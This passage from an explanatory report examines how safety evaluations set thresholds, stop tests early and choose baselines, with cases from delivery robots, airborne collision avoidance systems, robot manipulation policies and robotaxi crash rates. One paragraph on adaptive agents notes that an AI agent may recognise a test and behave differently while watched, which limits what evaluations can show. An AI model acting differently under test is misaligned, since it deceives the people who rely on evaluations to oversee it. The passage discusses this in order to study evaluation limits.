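With 1,000 trips and a 3% limit, the method allows up to 29 unsafe trips, so the maker in the example could use the setting with 22 and complete 70.0% of deliveries. The method guarantees a risk of at most 3% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of calibration data. The risk at a particular company's threshold can still exceed the limit. When the team used the method with a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels a program missed, that share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

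The method also requires that tightening the threshold never turns a safe trip into an unsafe one. Without this condition, the average risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The team's remedy is to give each trip its worst result at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. This requires running the same trips at every threshold, and it works well only if such reversals are rare. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that adding one more calibration case barely changes the result.

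### Adaptive agents and changed conditions

*Learn then Test* and selection with guaranteed risk assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from the conditions the system will face later. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, including the future one, is equally likely. A robot calibrated in summer and used on icy pavements violates both assumptions. So does an agent that stores notes after each task, because its hundredth attempt may depend on the first 99.

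Testing parts of a task separately can also give false reassurance. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden factor determines whether an agent succeeds at every step of a task or at none. If that factor is favourable 1% of the time, separate tests of two steps would each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of completing both steps, but the real chance is one in 100. The team's deployment guarantees require the measured success rates to be upper limits whatever has happened before, and the tests don't check this.

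An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if one strategy governs all the agent's behaviour under test, that strategy limits what any combination of tests can reveal. More episodes would then give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves when watched.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply only to the average across all cases. A robot could meet a 3% limit overall while most of its unsafe events happen at night or involve wheelchair users. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend evaluating such groups separately, which again leaves fewer cases for each estimate.

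### Stopping a test early

Robot trials are expensive, so evaluators want to stop once the answer is clear, but testing repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If two systems are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the trials, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once is about 19%.

Stopping a test early doesn't always add error. If the plan requires at most 20 unsafe trips in 1,000, evaluators can stop at the 21st unsafe trip, because later trips can't change the verdict. A robot with a true unsafe-trip rate of 8% would reach that point after about 260 trips.

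Sequential tests allow evaluators to check after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE for deciding whether a new robot policy (the program that controls the robot) is better than an old one. Each trial gives both policies a score between 0 and 1. Like the monitor for the protective stop, N-SCORE uses a running product that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by:

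1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. With a weight of 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply the product by 1.5, and the reverse multiplies it by 0.5. If the new policy is no better, the product doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the product reaches 20. The proof limits the chance of declaring a policy better when it isn't, although the paper states the theorem as a limit on the chance that a policy declared better is no better.

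The team applied N-SCORE to existing results for two policies on ten tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots. The original study had used 200 trials per policy for each simulated task and 50 for each real one. The totals for both policies were:

| | Fixed number of trials | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 (26% fewer) | 598 (70% fewer) |
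| Real robots | 500 | 388 (22% fewer) | 286 (43% fewer) |

Partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed, cuts more trials because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. It also measures something different, since a policy can make more progress on average and still finish fewer tasks. The size of the reduction depends on the original numbers of trials, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary for the real robots. With success or failure as the score, N-SCORE was inconclusive on three of the five real-robot tasks. STEP, an earlier method designed for such scores, needed fewer trials in total (1,280 in simulation and 376 on real robots).

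N-SCORE also assumes independent trials under constant conditions, and Snyder and colleagues tested it on task performance, not on rare unsafe events. When unsafe rates are 1% and 2%, about 97% of paired trials have the same outcome for both robots and leave the product unchanged. Even with the best constant weight, the product would take roughly 1,700 trials per robot on average to reach 20. A one-sided test with a fixed number of trials requires about 1,800 per robot for 80% power, so stopping early would save few trials in a comparison this close.

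## Baselines and unfavourable results in aviation

Mid-air collisions between airliners are far rarer than the unsafe trips in the delivery-robot examples. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year. By the rule of three, a new warning system fitted to all of them would need about 26 years without a collision before we could be 95% confident that it matched that rate. Aviation engineers therefore compare warning systems in simulation, where they count near misses and use the system in current use as the baseline.

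### Missed conflicts and unnecessary alerts

Regulators require large airliners to carry a collision avoidance system, usually TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which are radios that reply with an aircraft's identity and altitude. If a collision looks likely within the next minute or so, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

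A sensitive setting gives pilots more time to manoeuvre, but it produces more advisories when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. These unnecessary alerts disrupt air traffic, and pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system. A less sensitive setting produces fewer unnecessary alerts but misses more conflicts or detects them too late.

The usual unsafe event in the simulations is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same moment. Katz, Moss and their co-authors cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

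risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every near collision. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk by an estimated factor of about eight (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one of the two aircraft had it, and about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) if both had it and their pilots responded.

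When near collisions are very rare even in simulation, evaluators can use importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then weight the results to correct for this. If one kind of encounter is 100 times as common in the simulation as in real flight, each one gets a weight of 1/100.

Like an ROC curve, the risk ratio stays the same when dangerous encounters become more common. It also doesn't count unnecessary alerts, so a system that alerted in almost every encounter could have an excellent ratio.

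James Kuchar, who co-wrote the review, introduced the system operating characteristic curve to show both sides of the trade-off. For each alert threshold, it plots the probability of a successful alert (vertical axis) against the probability of an unnecessary one (horizontal axis). The curve looks like an ROC curve, but an alert counts as successful only if the aircraft then avoid the collision. A system that always gave a correct warning two seconds before impact would be perfect on an ROC curve, but its success rate on Kuchar's curve would be zero because the standard simulated pilot takes five seconds to react.

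An alert can also come too early. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may be unclear which will end up higher, and an early advisory could send a pilot the wrong way.

### Tuning ACAS X against TCAS

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, and changing them is slow. Version 7.1 contained few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). The paper describes the tuning of TCAS's successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

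The engineers assign a penalty to each near collision, each alert and each change of advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation, and stores the results in a table for use on the aircraft.

Holland and colleagues decided whether ACAS X was good enough by comparing it with TCAS on each metric separately, not by its total cost, which is a weighted sum. They required ACAS X to be equal to or better than TCAS on every metric. After each round of tuning, they ran both systems through identical encounters, compared the results and adjusted the costs. They went through nine versions in 15 months.

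For safety, they simulated millions of encounters from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. The risk ratios for the ninth version were:

| | Induced | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

Unresolved near collisions happen with or without the system, while induced ones happen only because the system intervened. For every 10,000 near collisions that would occur without any system, 148 occur with ACAS X, which causes 81 of them. The split matters because a system could lower the total while causing more near collisions. The two parts for TCAS add up to 3.52%, not the reported total of 3.60%. The unresolved figure is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would give the right total and match the 66% improvement the paper reports.

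The paper also reports alert counts for all nine versions. The first three alerted less often than TCAS but issued more disruptive instructions to climb or descend. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The ninth version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

ACAS X still broke the rule on one metric. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, for example by telling a climbing pilot to climb faster. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a strong one and weakens it. TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. The summary table includes strengthening but not weakening, so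 even a rule that covers every listed metric depends on which metrics are listed.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract and the summary table give a 59% reduction in alerts, while the body gives 50%. The reduction in reversals is 68% in the text and 65% in the table. The paper doesn't explain either difference. ACAS X is well ahead whichever figures are used, but anyone who quotes only the abstract will use the more favourable figure for alerts.

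The alert comparison may also favour ACAS X because of where the data came from. It used more than 100,000 real encounters from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. If the programme recorded only encounters in which TCAS alerted, the data excluded any in which only ACAS X would have alerted.

Holland and colleagues describe no separate test set either. They used the same sources of encounters to guide the tuning and to report the results. With millions of simulated encounters, random sampling error matters little, but nine rounds of tuning could still have fitted ACAS X to peculiarities of the model. They mention a European model as a further check but give no separate results for it.

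### The UK's conflict alert

Air traffic controllers in the UK have a ground-based warning system, Short Term Conflict Alert, which uses radar to warn them about two minutes before two aircraft may come too close. It has more than 1,500 adjustable parameters, which staff at NATS, the country's main air traffic service, tuned by hand. Everson and Fieldsend, in *Multi-Objective Optimisation of Safety Related Systems*, had a computer search for better settings.

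They tested each setting on about 170,000 pairs of aircraft tracks, made up of past serious encounters and two weeks of ordinary traffic from 2001. The search started with the hand-tuned setting and 100 random ones, and discarded every setting that another one dominated. Only the hand-tuned setting and one random one survived. The program then repeatedly picked a survivor, changed about a fifth of its 912 routinely tuned parameters at random, and kept the new setting if no survivor was at least as good on both measures. After 6,000 runs, which took about 12 days, it had found 76 operating points. Three of them were:

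| Operating point | Serious encounters with an alert | Harmless encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest alerts | 38.55% | 0.08% |
| Middle | 64.87% | 0.52% |
| Most alerts | 67.86% | 3.68% |

Moving from the first point to the middle one catches another 26% of the serious encounters and adds few false alerts, while moving on to the third catches only another 3% and makes false alerts seven times as common. The hand-tuned setting was close to the middle point, where the curve bends, but several of the new settings dominated it. The percentage improvement was small, but it could remove many false alerts because the system checks so many harmless pairs.

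An earlier team had automated the tuning with a single score, a weighted sum of genuine alerts, false alerts and warning time. Everson and Fieldsend object that the weights have to be chosen before anyone knows the shape of the curve, and that the same weights can select very different settings on slightly different curves. For example, if the score is the percentage of genuine alerts minus 0.9 times the percentage of false ones, the third of the three points above scores 64.5 and the middle point 64.4. If a slightly different set of tracks lowered the third point's genuine alerts by half a percentage point, the middle point would be chosen instead, with one-seventh as many false alerts. Staff at NATS who have the whole curve can see how close the two scores are and choose the setting themselves.

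To check how much the results depended on the particular tracks, Everson and Fieldsend bootstrapped the database, resampling it 500 times and recalculating the alert rates. The spread shows how much the rates might vary from one set of traffic to another, but not how much the search exaggerated them, because the samples come from the same tracks that the search used to choose the best settings. Averaged over many samples, each rate matches its value in the original database. If a setting catches 65% of serious encounters there but would catch only 62% in new traffic, the bootstrap results will still centre on 65%.

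Part of the lead over the hand-tuned setting may therefore be luck. The search began with that setting and kept whatever did better on these tracks. NATS had tuned the original setting on the same database, so neither it nor the settings found by the search were tested on separate data. Everson and Fieldsend would have preferred to repeat the search on several independent data sets, but collecting and labelling them was expensive, and serious encounters were so rare that every set would have had to reuse them. Ordinary traffic is plentiful, so a few later weeks of it could at least have given an unbiased estimate of the false alert rate.

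### Speed changes that missed the targets

Companies planning to fly air taxis through narrow corridors over cities want them to avoid collisions without leaving their route. One proposal was for the aircraft to change speed instead of climbing or turning. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) designed such a system with the ACAS X method and found that it worked badly.

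The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets targets for systems equivalent to TCAS. The risk ratio must be at most 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and at most 0.04 when it has one. Used alone, the speed system missed both targets. Its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of the systems that climb or turn, and it alerted three to four times as often, so the other systems dominated it.

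The main reason is physical. When two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, slowing down only delays the collision. Speed changes also take effect slowly, so the system has to alert early. Changing the costs in the design would not remove either problem.

Adding speed advisories to one of the other systems lowered the risk ratio slightly but produced many more alerts. The team then modelled pilots who might not follow every instruction, assuming a 10% chance that a pilot ignores all of the advice, however many kinds there are. Under this model, adding speed to vertical and horizontal advisories lowered the chance that the pilot follows any particular kind from about 68% to 54%, and raised the probability of a near collision by 44%, from 3.31 to 4.77 per 10,000 encounters.

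Nearly all of that increase comes from simulated pilots who follow only the speed advisory. The result therefore depends on the assumption that pilots are equally likely to ignore each kind of advice, which the team did not test on real pilots. They conclude that speed advisories might still help aircraft that respond automatically.

ICAO had set its targets before the study, so the researchers could not loosen them to fit their results. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues cite this study when they report that speed changes have limited benefit in the last moments before a collision. They suggest that speed changes may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier in a flight.

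### The European validation

European authorities ran their own tests of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, ran the same simulations with ACAS Xa and TCAS 7.1. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the two systems in simulated encounters based on European radar data and equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

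It was guided by acceptability criteria from 2015, seven years before the report. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes European indicators for ACAS Xa in two tiers of importance. Each indicator has a rationale and a proposed acceptance threshold.

In EUROCONTROL's real radar encounters, ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS. The data included any encounter in which either system alerted, so this comparison avoids the possible gap in the American data. ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than TCAS's when all pilots followed the advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. The 2013 paper reported a 59% lower risk ratio, but the traffic and software version were different, so we can't tell how much of that earlier advantage came from tuning ACAS X on the American model.

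The report's summary also lists five areas in which ACAS Xa did worse. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective. ACAS Xa also caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet. The other three were:

| Measure | ACAS Xa | TCAS 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters that triggered an advisory | 85% | 97% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which pilots got less than five seconds' notice before an advisory | 104 | 71 |
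| Advisories to slowly climbing or descending aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet from another | 6 | 1 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The first looks more worrying, but the very close encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories.

ACAS Xa would have failed under the 2013 rule, but EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it, partly because the loss between 5,000 and 13,500 feet was about ten times smaller than the overall benefit. EUROCONTROL decided how to weigh the two after seeing the results, but readers can dispute its judgement because the report lists what ACAS Xa does worse. EUROCONTROL also used two of the unfavourable results to improve training, recommending that pilots be told that some very close encounters trigger no advisory and that an advisory may come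 without a timely preliminary alert.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace. The agency's later opinion covers rules that would let aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1.

### What the simulations leave out

The European validation used a standard simulated pilot who responds after a fixed delay and with a fixed strength, plus some cases in which one pilot doesn't respond. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that such tests leave out too much of how people and sensors behave. Stroeve works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which helped develop the simulator that EUROCONTROL used.

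In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded in the standard way, and 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisory. When that pilot instead responded late, the manoeuvre conflicted with the other aircraft's new advisory and caused a near collision. Across all the simulations, the pilots' behaviour affected safety much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa did.

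Earlier validation studies accounted for altimeter errors only after each simulation, by adding a random error to the final distance between the aircraft. But an error during the encounter can change the advisory. In one TCAS example, the aircraft passed 684 feet apart without sensor errors. With errors, the system could misidentify which aircraft was higher and send them across each other's altitude, which left them 516 feet apart.

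Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters. Simulating the altimeter errors throughout raised the estimated probability of a near collision by:

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in climb or descent | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the designers may have over-tuned ACAS Xa to simulations that added the errors afterwards, though the comparison doesn't test this explanation. The encounters aren't weighted by how common they are, so the percentages can't be applied to real traffic. Stroeve concludes that the tests for approval should differ from those used during design. This extends the principle of keeping calibration and test data apart to the models of pilots and sensors.

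Stroeve found another problem that collision counts would not show. In some simulations of drones using ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, two drones on converging paths kept forcing each other off course. They stayed safely apart but never reached their destinations.

In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, partly because of how people and procedures interacted with warning systems. The pilots of one aircraft had followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS resolution advisory. The conflict alert at the Swiss control centre was off for maintenance, which Everson and Fieldsend mention as another likely factor. Pilot procedures now give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction.

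### Incident reports

Real incidents can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. In the UK, the Airprox Board oversees the review of serious near misses, according to Everson and Fieldsend. But these reports often lack a denominator. If pilots report 40 near misses in one year and 60 in the next, flying may have become more dangerous, or there may have been more flights, or pilots may have become more willing to report.

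TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message every time they issue a resolution advisory, and regulators and researchers collect these messages. Dividing the number of advisories by the flight hours in the monitored area gives a rate that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. This rate leaves out conflicts in which the system issued no advisory, and finding those requires radar data. A fall in advisories after an update could mean fewer unnecessary alerts or more missed conflicts.

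### What regulation makes possible

Researchers who publish a new robot controller usually choose their own baseline, test conditions and definition of success. In aircraft collision avoidance, regulators and standards bodies define the near mid-air collision, the standard pilot and the target risk ratios, and every new system for airliners has to be compared with TCAS.

The standards documents also contain the decision logic as code or pseudocode, so others can run both systems, as EUROCONTROL and Stroeve did. However, Stroeve points out that the documents for ACAS Xa leave out the cost function behind its tables. Without that function, outsiders can't retrace how the designers tuned the system.

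The committees that write the standards include manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers. People who would suffer from a missed conflict or an unnecessary alert can therefore argue about the trade-off before approval. The designers regularly report their safety and alert figures to these committees, which also discuss evaluations by others.

Approval also depends on more than simulation. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters during development, then flew for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States. Those flights showed that the preliminary alerts and the tracking software needed changes. Few research groups could afford such tests, and a journal can't require a company to keep monitoring its product after publication. Aviation authorities can refuse to certify a system, which gives its makers a strong reason to investigate unfavourable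 results.

Shared standards have a drawback as well. If designers and regulators all use the same simulated pilot, every test can miss the same mistake.

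## Baselines and unfavourable results in robotics and self-driving vehicles

Most robotics researchers design their own tests, so readers need them to report details that standards bodies set for everyone in aviation. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers typically give a success rate with little information about how many times the robot tried, how each run started or how the robot failed.

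It can be unclear what counts as success. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table and then tip the cup over. Two of them thought it had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded.

### Shirts, pancakes and an energy bar

The team, from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, illustrated its advice with tests on its own robot arms. For each task, the team compared several policies trained on the same human demonstrations.

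Two policies folded a T-shirt 25 times each, five times from each of five starting positions. The first succeeded in 72% of runs and the second in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the positions, so every failure came from the other two. If the team had tested the first policy only from the three easy positions and the second only from the two hard ones, the first would have scored 100% and the second 50%.

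The first policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these starting positions. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight of its runs from the same four. Because the team had kept the starting positions the same, it could tell that something else had changed. A researcher who tested a new policy after the reorganisation and compared it with the old policy's earlier score would have blamed the new policy for failures caused by the change in the room.

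The pancake test, in which two arms had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate, shows what a success rate leaves out:

| Policy | Runs | Flipped the pancake | Picked it up | Completed the task | Collided with something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Second | 17 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Third | 23 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The third policy completed only 17% of its runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and nearly always failed at the same later step, so an engineer can work on that step. The first policy did better than the second on both completion and collisions, though the team estimated an 11% chance that the second was actually better at completing the task. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that chance would fall to almost zero. The collision counts are even weaker evidence, because 18 runs without a collision rule out only rates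 above about 15%.

In a third test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it usually had not grasped the bar or had dropped it too early. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it somewhere else. Collisions with other objects did not count as failures, so the success rate measures only task completion. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns against treating such rates as direct evidence of safety.

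Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criteria before the test and that someone else score the runs. Evaluators should match the starting positions, for example by overlaying a photograph of the intended scene on the live camera image. They should also alternate between policies in one session without knowing which one is running. The report should give the number of runs, the dates, the starting positions and a description of the failures, and the team would also like researchers to release the recordings.

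### Has practice changed?

Practice has improved only in places. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 robot-model papers from 2023 to 2025. They typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or paired tests. Only five came out after the 2024 recommendations, so the survey mostly describes earlier habits, but those five also left out these statistics.

One of the five is *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. It reports ten real trials for most tasks and five for a packing task, because time was short. For the simulated tasks, the developers ran 100 trials on each of the last five saved versions of the model and reported the best score. If all five versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would average nearly 56%. Scoring a baseline the same way inflates its result by a similar amount, so the comparison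 is fairer but both scores are still too high.

Some papers now acknowledge the uncertainty but don't report its size. *NoTVLA* (2025) used 20 real trials per task and method and states that such estimates have wide intervals, but omits the intervals "to keep the reporting compact". If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the 95% interval is 46% to 88%. *Physical AI* notes that even 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2%.

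A measure of spread can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a success rate of 6.25% plus or minus zero for a policy that picked up and placed an object in two of 32 trials in each of two sessions. The paper explains that the zero means only that the two sessions had the same rate. Treating the 64 trials as independent gives an interval from about 1.7% to 15.2%.

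Other recent tests follow more of the advice. In *F4R* (2026), all methods had the same starting positions, number of trials and time limit, and the person scoring the videos did not know which method was running. Ambiguous runs counted as failures. But each real-world condition had only 20 trials per task. RoboArena, which *FailBench* (2026) describes, compared seven policies in 600 double-blind episodes at seven institutions, but Arkhangelskiy notes that its rankings have no confidence intervals. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

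Arkhangelskiy, who works for Positronic Robotics, also built a public test in which one robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. The software picked the next model at random, and the operator did not know which model was running. The operator could intervene only with a safety stop. A person controlling the same arm remotely provided the human baseline.

| Model | Speed as a share of human speed | Episodes with a safety stop |
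|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.8% | 7 of 165 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 13.3% | 7 of 165 |
| ACT | 10.5% | 3 of 151 |
| SmolVLA | 6.4% | 22 of 118 |

The speed calculation counts any item the robot can't recover as taking the maximum 240 seconds, so failures also lower the speed measure. SmolVLA did worse than the others on both measures. ACT was slower than the top two but had fewer safety stops. This could be a real trade-off, but three stops against seven is weak evidence. Different models also led on different measures. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the highest relative speed, and ACT had the highest chance of beating the human's time on an item.

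### What makes a robot baseline fair

A new robot policy can beat a baseline because it is better, because the baseline was given a harder test, or because developers gave the baseline less attention. The Toyota Research Institute tried to rule out the last two explanations in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, adapted it to one task at a time, and compared it with a baseline policy trained from scratch on that one task.

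For real robots, the team grouped the trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy made one attempt from the same starting arrangement of objects, in random order, so any fading of the afternoon light would affect all the policies. The evaluators used an image overlay to restore the arrangement between attempts, and they did not know which policy was running.

Such precautions matter because small changes in the scene can affect results more than the choice of model. In Arkhangelskiy's test, moving the camera and bin from the same side to opposite sides changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points, while GR00T led π0.5 by only four points at the 30-second mark. The test did not repeat each starting arrangement for every model, so chance differences between arrangements add noise to the results.

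Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. The Toyota team used the same network design and task demonstrations for both policies. It trained the real-robot baseline for 100,000 steps and adapted the large pretrained model for 30,000. In simulation, it also removed stretches of the demonstrations in which the robot barely moved, because this helped the baseline. Arkhangelskiy instead used each model's published default settings. This equalises effort in one sense, but it favours models whose defaults happen to suit the task. An alternative is to give every system the same number of tuning attempts and publish that number. If the systems have adjustable thresholds, the baseline's threshold also needs tuning on calibration data.

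The stopping rule can change the result even when everything else matches. In one Toyota task, turning a mug the right way up, every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. The simulation had a fixed time limit, but evaluators decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, success was about as low as in simulation. An evaluator could also favour a new policy by giving it more time, which is another reason to hide from evaluators which policy is running.

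The rules for human help should be the same for every system. If an operator may put a dropped object back within reach of one robot, but another robot's run ends when it drops something, the first robot's completion rate includes tasks completed with the operator's help. Either both robots or neither should get this help, and the report should count the interventions separately. The same applies to help from remote employees who guide delivery robots.

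### The results of 1,800 real trials

The Toyota team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each real task had 50 trials per policy and condition, and most simulated tasks had 200. The table below counts the comparisons of success rates between the adapted model and the baseline. Familiar tasks are those included in the large model's general training. Changed conditions include unfamiliar objects, lighting or robot stations.

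| Tasks and conditions | Adapted model better | No clear difference | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, real robot, usual conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar, real robot, changed conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Familiar, simulation, usual conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Familiar, simulation, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| New and longer, real robot, usual conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The adapted model had a clear lead when the team combined the tasks within each group, but most comparisons on individual tasks under usual conditions were inconclusive, even with 50 or 200 trials per policy. The model led on more tasks under changed conditions. In one of the new tasks, setting a breakfast table, the baseline never succeeded, and the large model made more progress even when adapted on only 15% of the demonstrations.

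The paper also describes where the large model did badly. Without adaptation, it was no better than the baseline in any of the eight real-robot comparisons and clearly worse in three. The adapted model did worse than the baseline at turning a cup upside down in simulation. It succeeded in 33.5% of the 200 runs, and in 89 runs the robot never left its starting position. It also did worse at stacking plates under changed conditions, where the team found no consistent pattern in the failures.

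After the tests, the team discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the general training data with values meant for a different source. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team trained a corrected model and tested it on familiar tasks in simulation. The correction made little difference under usual conditions and improved results under changed ones. This check used the model before adaptation, so it doesn't show how much the error affected the adapted model on real robots.

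A second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.3% of those runs, and the team corrected five runs. In April 2026, the team released the outcomes of individual trials in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), so other researchers can redo the comparisons.

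The study provides strong evidence about task performance, but it mainly measures success and the share of steps completed, so it can't show whether the large model is safer than the baseline.

### Disengagements and human crash rates

Human drivers are the obvious baseline for self-driving cars, but nobody can test both in identical traffic. Companies and regulators have used two rough substitutes for a direct comparison.

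A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over from the software because it fails or because the driver thinks letting it continue is unsafe. California's annual reports of these events made miles per disengagement a popular way to compare companies.

A disengagement is a kind of deferral, so a high count can reflect caution. Suppose one company's drivers take over whenever a cyclist comes close, and record 20 disengagements and no crashes in 10,000 miles. Another company's drivers wait longer, and record five disengagements and one crash over the same distance. The second company has four times as many miles per disengagement, and could improve that figure further by testing on empty roads. Once a company removes the test driver, these takeovers can no longer happen, although the car may still ask a remote worker for help.

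The second substitute is the number of crashes per million miles, compared with the rate for human drivers. This measures harm more directly, but the human rate needs several adjustments. The example below uses invented figures for crashes with injuries.

Suppose human drivers have 2.0 such crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on motorways, and drive 40% of their miles in cities. Their average is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A robotaxi company drives 95% of its miles in cities and has a rate of 1.5, which is 36% above the human average. But human drivers with the company's mix of roads would have a rate of 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.925, and the robotaxis' rate is 22% lower than that. A fuller adjustment would also match the cities, times of day and weather.

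The robotaxi and human crash rates should also cover crashes of similar severity. A robotaxi's sensors may record every scraped bumper, while human drivers often settle such damage without calling the police. Comparing all recorded robotaxi contacts with police reports would make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. Evaluators can restrict both rates to crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which are less likely to go unrecorded. Both rates should also use the same unit. A crash between two cars counts once in a list of crashes but twice in a list of crashed vehicles, and a rate per vehicle mile should use the list of vehicles for both humans and robotaxis.

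Even injury crashes can be missing from police records. If the police record only two-thirds of the injury crashes in the example, correcting for this raises the human rate from 1.925 to about 2.9 and the robotaxis' advantage from 22% to 48%. Leaving out the correction usually favours the human drivers, but the correction is an estimate, so the report should give the comparison with and without it.

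The most serious crashes are the best recorded but also the rarest. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than the national rate.

Neither disengagement counts nor crash rates show a threshold trade-off by themselves. A disengagement count records how often the software or the driver ended autonomous driving, but not what would have happened if the software had kept control. A crash rate measures harm only at the settings the company used, and it leaves out trips the cars refused, abandoned or delayed. A company could therefore halve its crash rate by cancelling every trip in the rain, or reduce crashes by making its cars stop more readily, even if they then blocked ambulances.

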